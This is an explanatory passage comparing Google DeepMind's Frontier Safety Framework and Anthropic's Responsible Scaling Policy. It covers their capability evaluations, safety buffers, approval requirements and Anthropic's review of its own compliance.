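Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for severe risks from the company's most capable models. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that builds on early-warning evaluations and includes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. The company also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical capability level, which leaves some room for underestimates. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

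Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, but it doesn't specify a fine-tuning budget or how much effort to put into bringing out a model's capabilities. The version that took effect in July, which was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, has stricter rules for comparisons with other developers' models. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

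Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned using 1 per cent of compute to bring out a model's capabilities, and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous capability level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It said that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

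Anthropic had also found practical problems when it reviewed its own compliance that year. Its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.
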